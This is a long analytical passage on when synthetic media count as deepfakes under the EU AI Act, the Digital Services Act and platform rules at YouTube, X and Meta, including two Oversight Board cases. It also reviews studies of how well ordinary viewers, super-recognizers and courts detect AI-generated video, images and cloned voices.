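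The word "foreseeable" also limits the standard. A company that puts a deepfake in its staff newsletter, or on a page for subscribers, need not assume that the general public will see it. Publishers also need not consider what third parties do with the content beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. This limit has little effect on public social network posts, since almost anyone may see them and the audience nearly always includes some vulnerable people.

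A larger gap is that the AI Act's labelling duty covers only professional use. People who make a deepfake for personal reasons don't have to label it, however many viewers it misleads.

### The Commission's examples

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line without saying which criterion decides each. The table lists the most plausible reason for each example.

| Content | Deep fake? | Deciding criterion |
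|---|---|---|
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | Existence: the scene is impossible |
| Mice debating cheese in human language | No | Existence: the scene is impossible |
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | False appearance: staff may think the executive recorded it |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing news | Yes | False appearance: the presenters never spoke the words |
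| A product image that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | False appearance: the image is untruthful |
| A real car against a generated background | No, if the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car | False appearance: the background hardly matters |
| A cartoon based on a picture of a historical event | No | False appearance: nobody takes a cartoon for a recording |
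| A presenter in front of an animation of retreating glaciers | No | False appearance: viewers expect an illustration |

The image of a flying sphinx is excluded even though the Eiffel Tower exists and the image may show it perfectly. This helps publishers, because a small child might well believe in flying sphinxes, but the existence criterion seems to exclude the image without considering what children would believe. However, the Commission excludes impossible scenes only where they also "have no potential to mislead". A regulator dealing with a video for toddlers could use those words to take the audience into account.

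The executive's avatar easily meets the resemblance and existence criteria. The results it announces may be accurate and the employees may be sensible adults, but they would wrongly believe that their boss sat in front of a camera. If the company had already told them that avatars deliver all its announcements, they would no longer expect a recording, and the answer might change.

Two equally convincing alterations can have different legal status. The invented street in the car advertisement could be just as realistic as the avatar, but the advertiser does not have to label it because people look at such an advertisement to learn about the car. A news organization that made a similar change to the background of a war photograph might have to label it, because the Commission treats substantial editing of journalistic images as likely to affect what people believe.

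Satire is subject to a lighter disclosure duty. The publisher of a doctored image that mocks a real politician must still disclose the manipulation, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the joke. That avoids the problem with the oversized disclaimer in California's law. The lighter duty applies only if the satire is evident to the people who see it. Content that is both informative and creative needs the ordinary label.

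### The parallel rule for large platforms

A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes has no labelling duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. However, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks their services create. One measure listed in Article 35(1)(k) is to distinguish realistic fakes "through prominent markings". The article's description of these fakes, which includes the words "falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful", closely matches Article 3(60) of the AI Act.

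The Commission points out that this provision also covers fakes made without AI. For example, a real video given a false soundtrack with ordinary editing software can fall under the Digital Services Act but not the AI Act. However, the provision is weaker in that marking is only one of several measures a platform may choose.

### What the platforms ask

The platforms had their own realism tests before the EU's labelling duty began to apply. EU DisinfoLab (2023) compared Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that their definitions differed. TikTok and X had rules on "synthetic media", but only TikTok and Facebook mentioned AI directly in their disinformation policies.

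YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (March 2024) requires creators to disclose realistic content that a viewer "could easily mistake" for a real person, place, scene or event. YouTube did not say which viewer it had in mind. The word "easily" suggests a higher threshold than the EU's, since a fake that only a few inattentive people believe may not require disclosure.

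The examples in YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* clarify the test. Creators must disclose a realistic missile flying towards a real city, but not an animated missile. They also need not disclose a generated backdrop that makes a car seem to move, which matches the Commission's view of car advertisements. They can clone their own voice for dubbing without disclosure, but must disclose cloning someone else's. One example fits the test badly, since creators must disclose AI-generated music even though it might not imitate any real performance.

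Since May 2026, YouTube has positioned its AI label according to how realistic the video looks. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that photorealistic AI content would carry a label directly below the player, or on the video itself for short clips, while animated or unrealistic content would have its disclosure in the expanded description. YouTube had previously reserved the more prominent label for sensitive subjects such as elections, health and finance. The new rule is easier to apply, but it gives a synthetic holiday scene the same label as a synthetic bombing. YouTube has also begun to label some undisclosed videos automatically.

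X's test also requires a risk of harm. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), which predates the company's renaming as X, forbids media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". It also covers genuine footage in a false context. X later merged these rules into a broader policy on authenticity. The wording did not change, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*.

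In March 2026 X added a narrower rule for creators who earn a share of its revenue. Those who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them lose that income for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again (Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026)). The rule depends on the video's origin and subject, so X does not have to show that any viewer would believe the video.

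Meta has two levels of labels for digitally created or altered media. Its *Misinformation* policy requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that has been digitally created or altered. Disclosed content gets a small "AI Info" label, which Meta also adds to still images when it finds the metadata that many generators embed. The stronger labels, High Risk and, if AI was involved, High Risk AI, are for realistic content that is especially likely to materially deceive the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them. Neither High Risk label makes a post less visible, but people who try to share the post see a warning.

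Meta's observer for its stronger labels is "the public", which seems closer to the ordinary viewer than to the EU's vulnerable part of an audience. However, the number of fakes Meta labels has depended less on this wording than on whether posts reach its policy teams.

### Two cases before the Oversight Board

In March 2025 the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested and taken to The Hague to face charges of crimes against humanity. According to Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), a Facebook user then reshared an eight-second video of a street protest. The footage was real but came from Serbia, and somebody had added the word "Netherland", chants of "Duterte!" and a patriotic Tagalog song, so that it looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands.

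The original post had about 100,000 views. Meta's software flagged it as possible misinformation, and Meta queued it for fact-checkers and temporarily ranked it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States. The fact-checkers had rated similar videos false but never reviewed this one. Meta's matching software did not treat it as a copy, partly because of the added song.

Meta left the post up without a label. In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, it told the Oversight Board that nobody had escalated the post to its policy teams, and that the post had appeared two months before the Philippine elections, which left time for others to correct it. The Board agreed that the post could stay up but found that Meta should have given it a High-Risk label. The Board considered the arrest of a former head of state a critical event in itself and thought Meta was wrong to consider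 only the election.

Some of the protesters were carrying Serbian flags, so an observant viewer could have spotted the deception. The Board still found a high risk of deceiving the public, citing the tense political situation and the many similar videos in circulation. It told Meta to publish its criteria for the labels and to give fact-checkers a separate queue for content that resembles items they have already rated.

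In the Haifa case, a Facebook page posted a fully synthetic video of ruined buildings and smoke on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran. The video was 23 seconds long, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The text on it began "Live now" and named Haifa, an Israeli city that Iranian missiles were then threatening. The page presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views.

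Six users reported the post, but Meta's systems sent none of the reports to a human reviewer. The news agency AFP had identified a very similar video as AI-generated. After the Board took the case, Meta said the post created no risk of imminent physical harm and needed no label. It added that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

On 10 March 2026 the Board overturned the decision to leave the video up without a High Risk AI label. It found that the video could seriously mislead people at a critical moment, because a supposed news outlet was presenting it as live footage while civilians' lives were in danger. The Board did not require removal, because it thought the video unlikely to cause violence and has long held that preventing people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting speech. A label was less intrusive than removal. Some members also wanted Meta to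 reduce the reach of such posts.

Several commenters recognized the video as AI-generated, and the Board noticed unrealistic white birds flying through the scene. But the user who appealed had complained of "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing the scene was synthetic. The Board did not treat the sceptical comments as a reason to withhold the label. In effect, it applied the foreseeable-audience standard, though it reached that standard through Meta's own rules.

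The Board also explained why the ordinary label had not appeared. Meta could add it automatically only to still images, so a video got one only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or the policy team stepped in. A page posing as a news outlet would not have disclosed this. The Board therefore recommended better detection, a separate policy on AI-generated content, and far more frequent use of the high-risk labels.

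In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Board co-chair Khaled Mansour reports Meta's reply of 8 May 2026. The company declined to write a separate policy and said it was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often. The original post was already gone, because the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts behind it.

### The case for the standard, and three objections

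People vary widely in their ability to spot fakes. In the portrait test described earlier, people in their sixties did much worse than people in their twenties. A rule based on the average viewer can therefore fail to protect the people most easily fooled. The foreseeable-audience standard also puts the burden on the publisher, who chose the channel and knows more than anyone else about who uses it. Requiring a label is a mild consequence because the content stays available to everyone. The same standard would be much harder to defend as grounds for a prison sentence.

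The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA, 2025) warned the European Commission that a catch-all labelling duty would cause "labelling fatigue" and make a label no more informative than its absence. EASA represents an industry that would rather not label its advertisements, but the arithmetic supports its concern. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts would seriously mislead someone. If publishers label 100 posts, including all 50, half of the labelled posts are misleading. If cautious publishers label 900, again including all 50, only 5.6% of the labelled posts are misleading, barely more than the 5% among all 1,000.

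Under the Commission's exceptions, colour correction, noise reduction, removing a passer-by and changing the background behind a car usually need no label. These exceptions cover edits to real material and apply much less to wholly generated images. An advertiser who generates a realistic image of a family eating breakfast will probably have to label it, because such a family could exist and viewers may think it does.

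Publishers also complain, with some reason, that they cannot predict the result. They have to guess who will see an item and how the most easily misled of those people will react, without knowing how many misled viewers are too many. Considering only foreseeable audiences helps with a newsletter but hardly at all with a public post. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, can demonstrate compliance by following its measures, and authorities may count this in their favour when they set a fine. Publishers can otherwise protect themselves by labelling anything doubtful, which makes their position more predictable but produces the extra labels that EASA fears.

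Even accurate labels may lose their meaning if people see them constantly. The Commission warns of similar "banner blindness" with chatbots. One answer is that an Article 50 label describes how the content was made, not whether it is false, so a label on harmless content is still correct. Viewers may take the label as a warning of falsehood, though.

Meta's two levels of labelling offer a better answer, because a modest label can be common while a stronger one stays rare enough to notice. This works only if Meta puts the strong label on the posts that need it. Weeks after the Haifa video first spread, the Board found several versions of it on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

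## How well ordinary viewers detect synthetic media

The reasonable-person test and the foreseeable-audience test both depend on what untrained people can see and hear. Detection results vary widely with the medium and the generator, and partly with how experimenters ask the question.

### The evidence up to 2024

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Because that interval includes 50%, they concluded that people did not do significantly better than chance. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images.

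This is weak evidence that people were guessing. The interval for audio runs from 38% to 83% and comes from only eight results, which presumably varied a good deal. If some fakes were obvious and others excellent, the average describes neither kind. Diel and colleagues also converted odds ratios to a detection accuracy of 39%, which they called "below chance". If that figure is the share of fakes people caught, we can't tell whether it is below chance without knowing how many authentic items the same people called fake.

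With feedback training, AI support or exaggerated artifacts, average accuracy in the pooled studies rose to 65%. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found a similar 62.2% in experiments designed to improve people's detection of fake faces, but advised caution about the practical relevance of this result.

The political-speech experiments by Groh and colleagues, from the same period, show how quickly fake audio can become harder to detect. In the first experiment, voice actors recorded the fabricated speeches, and people were 57% accurate when they read a transcript and 81% accurate when they heard the audio. In a later experiment with AI-cloned voices, accuracy on audio alone was about 65%. The difference was smaller for video with sound, where people caught 83% of the deepfakes with an actor's voice and 72% of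 those with a cloned voice. They recognized 86% of the authentic videos.

### Public-speaking video

Every clip in the DF26 benchmark, built by Shykula and colleagues, shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They chose 271 real clips, used an AI model to write a description of each, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators. They also used the three open-source generators to make image-to-video clips, which continue from the first frame of the real clip. The 2,420 synthetic clips therefore closely resemble the real ones in subject and setting.

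Volunteer students, mostly from technical universities, watched the muted five-second clips in 232 sessions. The researchers did not record who took part, but estimate from the timestamps that about 118 people did. Each session contained 30 clips, half of them fake, in equal numbers from DF26, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. The last two collections consist mainly of swapped or re-animated faces.

The students recognized 76.0% of the real DF26 clips and caught 52.6% of the fakes. (The counts for the individual generators add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, slightly below the published 52.6%.) In the other two collections they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. They recognized real clips about equally often in all three, so they caught fewer fakes in DF26 because those fakes were harder to spot, not because they were more inclined to believe a clip was real.

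In a study by Shykula and colleagues, students flagged 52.6% of fakes and 24.0% of real clips. The gap between these rates shows that the students could tell fakes from real clips better than the paper suggests when it describes 52.6% as barely above chance and uses the subtitle *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*.

The results behind the average also vary widely between generators. The preference score in the table below is a rating from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It rises when people choose a generator's clips over a rival's. The last column shows results for GenD-PE, the detector that did best on average.

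| Generator | Preference score | Text-to-video clips caught | Image-to-video clips caught | GenD-PE's AUROC, text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% | not tested | 0.67 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% | not tested | 0.77 |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% | not tested | 0.71 |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% | not tested | 0.88 |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% | 25.2% | 0.71 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% | 33.6% | 0.59 |
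| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% | 46.0% | 0.83 |

Each percentage comes from roughly 100 to 130 answers, so sampling error could explain differences of a few points, but not the gap between 25.2% and 76.5%.

The study's most important result is that students called 25.2% of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fake. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so perfect fakes would have scored about the same. Each of the LTX clips starts from the first frame of one of the real videos, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result.

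The result covers only what people can see. Three of the nine detectors reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84 on the same LTX clips, so the generator left traces that software could detect.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and they did badly on DF26 as a whole. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on CelebDF++. DFD-FCG fell from 0.94 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. If people's judgments follow the bell-curve model behind d′, the students' two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, roughly level with the best detector on DF26.

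Much of the problem was out-of-date training. Retraining GenD-PE on a few of HunyuanVideo 1.5's image-to-video clips raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, but did not improve it on Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 hardly changed the average, and using clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it.

### Everyday scenes and other video

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 U.S. adults on silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. Each person saw nine AI clips, made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and nine real clips on matching topics. Participants correctly classified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, with no overall bias towards answering "AI" or "real".

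Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. The weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Older participants did worse but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. So the viewers a foreseeable-audience standard is meant to protect have little idea that they need protection, and can't be relied on to seek help.

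Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people without professional experience 36 muted clips, half of them real. Overall accuracy was 60%. Viewers correctly classified 64% of the real clips, 79% of the image-to-video clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips, which came from Veo 3. They also correctly classified 49% of the "outpainted" clips, in which AI extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame.

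Viewers called 43% of the Veo 3 clips AI-generated, compared with 36% of real clips, so they did slightly better than guessing. Subject matter made a large difference, and viewers recognized only about 48% of the real clips of natural environments as real. Overall, viewers answered "AI" for about 46% of the clips, when half were AI-generated, which does not support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers leaned towards assuming that clips were synthetic.

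Image-to-video was the easiest kind of fake for viewers to spot in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues but mostly the hardest in DF26, although both studies used a generator made by Lightricks. DF26 used a newer version and started from frames of real footage. Sarfraz and colleagues also had only six clips of each kind, each kind from a single generator, so their study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the software.

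Comparing separate studies over time is risky for similar reasons. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,901 students ten-second videos from a collection published in 2020. The students caught 50% of the fakes and recognized 75% of the real videos, almost exactly the DF26 result, even though the generators were years older. The comparison inside DF26 is better evidence that fakes have become harder to spot, because the same people judged all three collections under the same conditions.

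### Still images

Synthetic portraits became indistinguishable from real ones before video did. In another experiment, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 face generator, after the researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws. The students called 31% of the synthetic faces fake, and 33% of the real ones. Their average AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A detector trained for this kind of image classified 97% of the same faces correctly. In the video experiment, the students did better than the software, classifying 63% correctly while the better of two older detectors managed 49%.

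More recent generators can produce whole scenes that are nearly as hard to detect. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran an online game in which 165 users completed 233 sessions of 20 images. The real images were web photographs of men and women, and Midjourney v7 generated the synthetic ones from the photographs' captions. Users were 53.8% accurate, slightly better than guessing. They identified 51.8% of the synthetic images and 55.8% of the real ones, and returning players barely improved.

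Pavão generated several images for each prompt and kept the most convincing. The result therefore describes the best output of one generator, and a random sample would have been easier to detect. Pavão defends the choice because people who post synthetic portraits also select the best ones. That is a reasonable argument for a rule about deception. Selection may also help explain why Kamali and colleagues found accuracy above 70% in the large image test described earlier. Accuracy on individual images in Pavão's game ranged from 26% to 87%, varying as much as it did across the generators in DF26.

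### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners could tell if a voice was human and whose voice it was. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers.

300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the voice clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier.

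For the second, another 304 listeners, who were not told that some voices were AI-generated, heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" about 80% of the time. Listeners rarely made this mistake with two different people, even though the researchers had paired speakers who sounded alike. A clone can thus pass as a particular person even to listeners who would have some chance of noticing, if asked, that it was synthetic. In a fraudulent phone call, who the listener thinks is calling probably matters more than whether they could detect the clone if asked.

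*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result from the same company's software. Its 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices "human", a difference that could be due to chance. This may be partly because the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both sets, which are cues in ordinary recordings.

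The same researchers also found that listeners doubt real voices more when they also hear convincing fakes. In one experiment, they mixed 40 real recordings with generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular and were fairly easy to spot. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human. In another, they mixed the same 40 recordings with clones, and the figure was 62%. When the researchers combined all the voices in a single test, listeners called 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones human.

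In *Warning*, an earlier experiment on speech deepfakes, hearing examples beforehand helped listeners very little, with an AUROC of 0.76 for those who had heard them and 0.74 for those who had not. Averaging many listeners' answers for each clip raised the AUROC to about 0.95. A panel of ordinary people can therefore identify clips that individual members would often get wrong, which matters if a court or regulator uses a survey to decide what "people" can distinguish.

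*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large game-based study in which native speakers detected synthetic voices better than non-native speakers, older people did worse than younger people, and experience in information technology made no difference.

The table compares the main results. The gap is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, and it is zero for a perfect fake.

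| Material | Synthetic items called synthetic | Authentic items called synthetic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches with sound and cloned voices | 72% | 14% | 58 |
| DF26, all generators | 53% | 24% | 29 |
| Voice clones, ordinary recordings | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Silent everyday scenes | 62% | 37% | 25 |
| Hand-picked Midjourney v7 images | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| Veo 3 text-to-video clips | 43% | 36% | 7 |
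| Voice clones, cleaned recordings | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 image-to-video clips | 25% | 24% | 1 |
| StyleGAN2 faces | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Ranking these by detection rate alone would be misleading. Viewers caught about the same share of the Midjourney images as of the DF26 clips, but they also suspected 44% of the real photographs in Pavão's game, so they barely distinguished the Midjourney images from real ones.

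### What an experiment counts as realism

Participants in nearly all these studies answer a yes/no question about one item at a time. This resembles coming across a clip online, and it is close to the AI Act's test of whether content "would falsely appear" authentic. Some researchers use a scale instead. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had students rate faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), and Lavan and colleagues asked how real a voice sounded from 0 to 100. In a pilot test by Lavan and colleagues, average ratings on such scales correlated strongly with yes/no answers, so the choice of format probably matters little.

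A forced choice is easier for the participant, who can compare the synthetic item with an authentic one. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked out the AI-generated item from a pair in which the other item was real, and they did best when they had visual cues. Because exactly one item in each pair is synthetic, a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" does not affect the results.

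An observer with the same sensitivity (d′) scores higher when choosing from a pair than when answering a yes/no question. An unbiased observer answers a yes/no question correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below a given value, and chooses correctly from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2). The participants who judged everyday scenes had an average d′ of 0.66, which gives 63% for yes/no questions and 68% for pairs.

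A lawmaker who writes "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" could mean that viewers can't pick out the fake when they see it beside an authentic image, or that they can't recognise it as fake when they see it alone. The literal wording suggests a comparison, but people who come across a fake nude of a neighbour have no authentic one to compare it with.

Companies and leaderboards often measure which clips people prefer rather than whether people can detect synthetic ones. Artificial Analysis rates video generators with the Elo system, which was devised for chess. A generator gains points when people prefer its clip to a rival's, and gains more if the rival is highly rated. Under the standard formula, Grok Imagine 1.0's 205-point lead over HunyuanVideo 1.5 means that people would prefer Grok's clip about three times in four.

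In the DF26 results, these scores do not predict deception. Grok Imagine had the highest preference score of the seven generators, and students detected its clips most often. HunyuanVideo had the lowest score, and students detected its text-to-video clips least often. The rank correlation between preference score and detection rate is about 0.68, although with so few generators this could be chance. Voters may reward sharp detail, flattering light or close adherence to the prompt, none of which makes a clip look like a webcam recording. A policy that applied only to generators above a certain preference score could have covered Grok Imagine and missed LTX 2.3, whose image-to-video clips the students could not tell from real footage.

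### From the laboratory to casual viewing

People in these experiments know that some items are fake, and their only task is to find them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 40 people, found that knowing clips might be AI-generated made viewers search for anomalies instead of watching passively. Experiments that don't warn participants are therefore the best guide to ordinary viewing.

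Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in the UK five short videos of Tom Cruise and then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. One group saw only authentic videos, while another saw four authentic videos and a high-quality deepfake. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of the other group, so the deepfake had no measurable effect on the answers.

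A third group learned in advance that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, partly because nearly half the group chose more than one video, which counted as a failure. Of those who chose exactly one, roughly four in ten were right, about double the 20% expected from a random choice. The warning helped people somewhat, but it also made many of them suspicious of genuine videos.

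Unwarned viewers did better in the experiment by Groh and colleagues described earlier, where they voiced suspicion about 32.4% of deepfake videos and 6% of authentic ones. That detection rate is about 40 percentage points lower than when people were asked directly. The two groups' rates give a d′ of about 1.7 for people asked directly and 1.1 for unwarned viewers. The criterion c was 0.25 for the first group and 1.0 for the second, a strong lean towards "authentic". On these figures, about 30 of the 40 percentage points come from the difference in c, meaning that unwarned viewers were less willing to call a video fake. The comparison is rough because one group gave yes/no answers and researchers had to interpret the other group's comments.

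People who haven't been warned about fakes are most vulnerable when they hear audio without video. In one experiment, they voiced suspicion about 13.0% of the cloned audio clips and 8.6% of the authentic ones, so hardly anyone questioned a fake voice because they had noticed something wrong with it. The experiment had only 200 participants, but a phone call gives listeners no more evidence than the clips did, and usually no warning either.

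Experiments also contain far more fakes than most feeds do. The DF26 participants did not know that 15 of their 30 clips were real, yet the number they called real clustered around 15, so they seem to have assumed an even split. Someone who expects few fakes will flag fewer items, so laboratory figures probably overstate how often viewers flag both synthetic and authentic media. Participants' extra time and attention also raise detection rates. DF26 participants could replay each clip ten times, and Xue and colleagues played theirs in a loop. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, much longer than it takes to scroll past one, and their quick answers were close to random.

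The choice of participants probably also makes the public seem better at detection than it is. Students at technical universities are young and familiar with software, and younger people did better in the portrait test described earlier. Pavão recruited largely through personal and professional contacts.

Some laboratory conditions make fakes harder to detect than they would be elsewhere. Most of the recent video experiments had no sound, although sound made people much more accurate in the political-speech experiments. Participants in those experiments mostly knew the speakers' voices, so sound would probably help less with a video of a stranger. The researchers also discarded their worst fakes, whereas a social media feed contains many careless ones. A deceiver would discard them too, so the selected clips are a more realistic test for deliberate fraud.

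Missing context can raise or lower viewers' accuracy in a detection test. A feed shows who posted a clip and what other people think of it. Commenters under the Haifa video pointed out that it was AI-generated, which could have helped later viewers, but the page posed as a news outlet, which gave them a reason to believe it.

These differences suggest that the catch rates in the table overstate how often casual viewers detect synthetic silent clips and still images. For video with sound, it is less clear whether the rates are too high or too low, because the lack of a warning lowers detection while the sound raises it.

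False alarms outside the laboratory are harder to predict. People who receive no warning rarely accuse authentic media of being fake, but the spread of synthetic media may be changing that. In *seeing is not believing*, a 2026 experiment with 100 participants, people who first watched clearly labelled AI videos doubted the human-made videos that followed more than people who watched only human-made videos did. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered.

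Changes in public suspicion can affect the result of any rule that compares the detection rate with the false-alarm rate. Suppose viewers flag 40% of a generator's clips and 20% of authentic ones, a clear difference. If viewers become more suspicious and flag 38% of authentic clips, but still flag 40% of synthetic ones, the gap almost disappears, and the generator's output counts as indistinguishable even though it has not improved.

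## The expert standard

Under the expert standard, synthetic media count as indistinguishable if a trained examiner cannot tell them from authentic media by inspection. Lawmakers might prefer this standard as more stable, because ordinary viewers' ability to spot fakes varies with their age, attention and level of suspicion. None of the laws and platform rules described so far uses it as a trigger. Experts usually come in later, when someone disputes an item and an institution has to decide whether it is real.

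The word "expert" covers people with very different abilities. Some are super-recognizers, who are naturally exceptional at recognizing faces and make up 1–2% of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Others have had a short lesson in spotting AI images. Forensic examiners can spend days on one file and use tools that detect what the eye cannot, such as the faint noise pattern a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. Researchers have mostly tested super-recognizers and briefly trained people, while courts hear from examiners. An examiner's verdict may also depend on software, so a rule that uses this standard has to specify which tools count as "inspection".

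### Courts, newsrooms and platforms

Newsrooms and platforms already rely on specialists, such as AFP's fact-checkers in the Haifa case and the policy teams that apply Meta's strongest labels. The policy teams, however, may have no forensic training.

American courts usually don't need an expert to authenticate a photograph. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a photograph needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the scene, such as a homeowner identifying a leak in her kitchen, is usually enough. The other side can call an examiner to dispute the photograph, but under Rule 702 the judge admits that testimony only if the examiner's methods are more likely than not reliable.

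The federal judiciary has considered two changes to the rules of evidence. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output that a party presents without an expert, such as a program's reconstruction of a car crash. It would not cover fakes that a party passes off as real, which are the subject of a separate draft, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an exhibit would first have to produce evidence of this, and the party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it was more likely authentic than not. The advisory committee on evidence rules held this draft in reserve instead of publishing it with Rule 707.

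*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes a case in which a California court rejected an AI-generated video that purported to show a real witness, and penalized its submission. The judge had noticed the witness's blurred face and flat voice herself.

Tan and colleagues tested how well people can tell real photographs from AI-generated ones when the images show the kind of evidence used in small disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them real. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time.

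Participants caught 93.0% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which Tan and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. Comparing the result with chance makes the fakes seem more convincing than they were, because participants also called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. They would therefore have called a perfect fake synthetic about 36% of the time. With roughly 200 answers per generator, the 13-point gap is unlikely to be luck, so people could still see some difference.

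They rejected 51.3% of the real receipt photographs, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Someone who handles receipts for a living would presumably know this, so an expert's knowledge of authentic objects may be as useful here as knowledge of generators.

The researchers also gave the images to four AI models from late 2025. In 800 decisions about real photographs, the models never called one fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes, so a court that relied on them would have admitted nearly all of those fakes. Newer models did far better in the portrait test described earlier, so these rates are probably out of date. People and models also made different mistakes, and that difference may last longer. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate ruined food that way,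 while all four models accepted it. On 15.2% of the images, most participants and most models were wrong.

### Natural skill

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, compared super-recognizers with ordinary participants on 80 real faces and 80 generated by StyleGAN3. Participants saw one face at a time and had ten seconds to judge whether it was real. The super-recognizers correctly identified 41% of the synthetic faces, compared with 30% and 31% in two groups of ordinary participants.

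The super-recognizers' sensitivity (d′) was only 0.02, however, so they called real and synthetic faces fake about equally often. The ordinary participants did worse than guessing, with a d′ of about −0.5, because they found the synthetic faces more convincing than the real ones. Natural skill therefore helped people avoid this systematic error but not detect the fakes. Results were similar when new participants had to choose the synthetic face from a pair, with super-recognizers right 54% of the time and the ordinary groups 42%.

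A second experiment used an older generator. In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues showed 200 faces to 36 super-recognizers and 89 motivated volunteers. According to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026), the super-recognizers were 57.3% accurate and the volunteers 50.7%. Some of the best individual scores came from people who were not super-recognizers.

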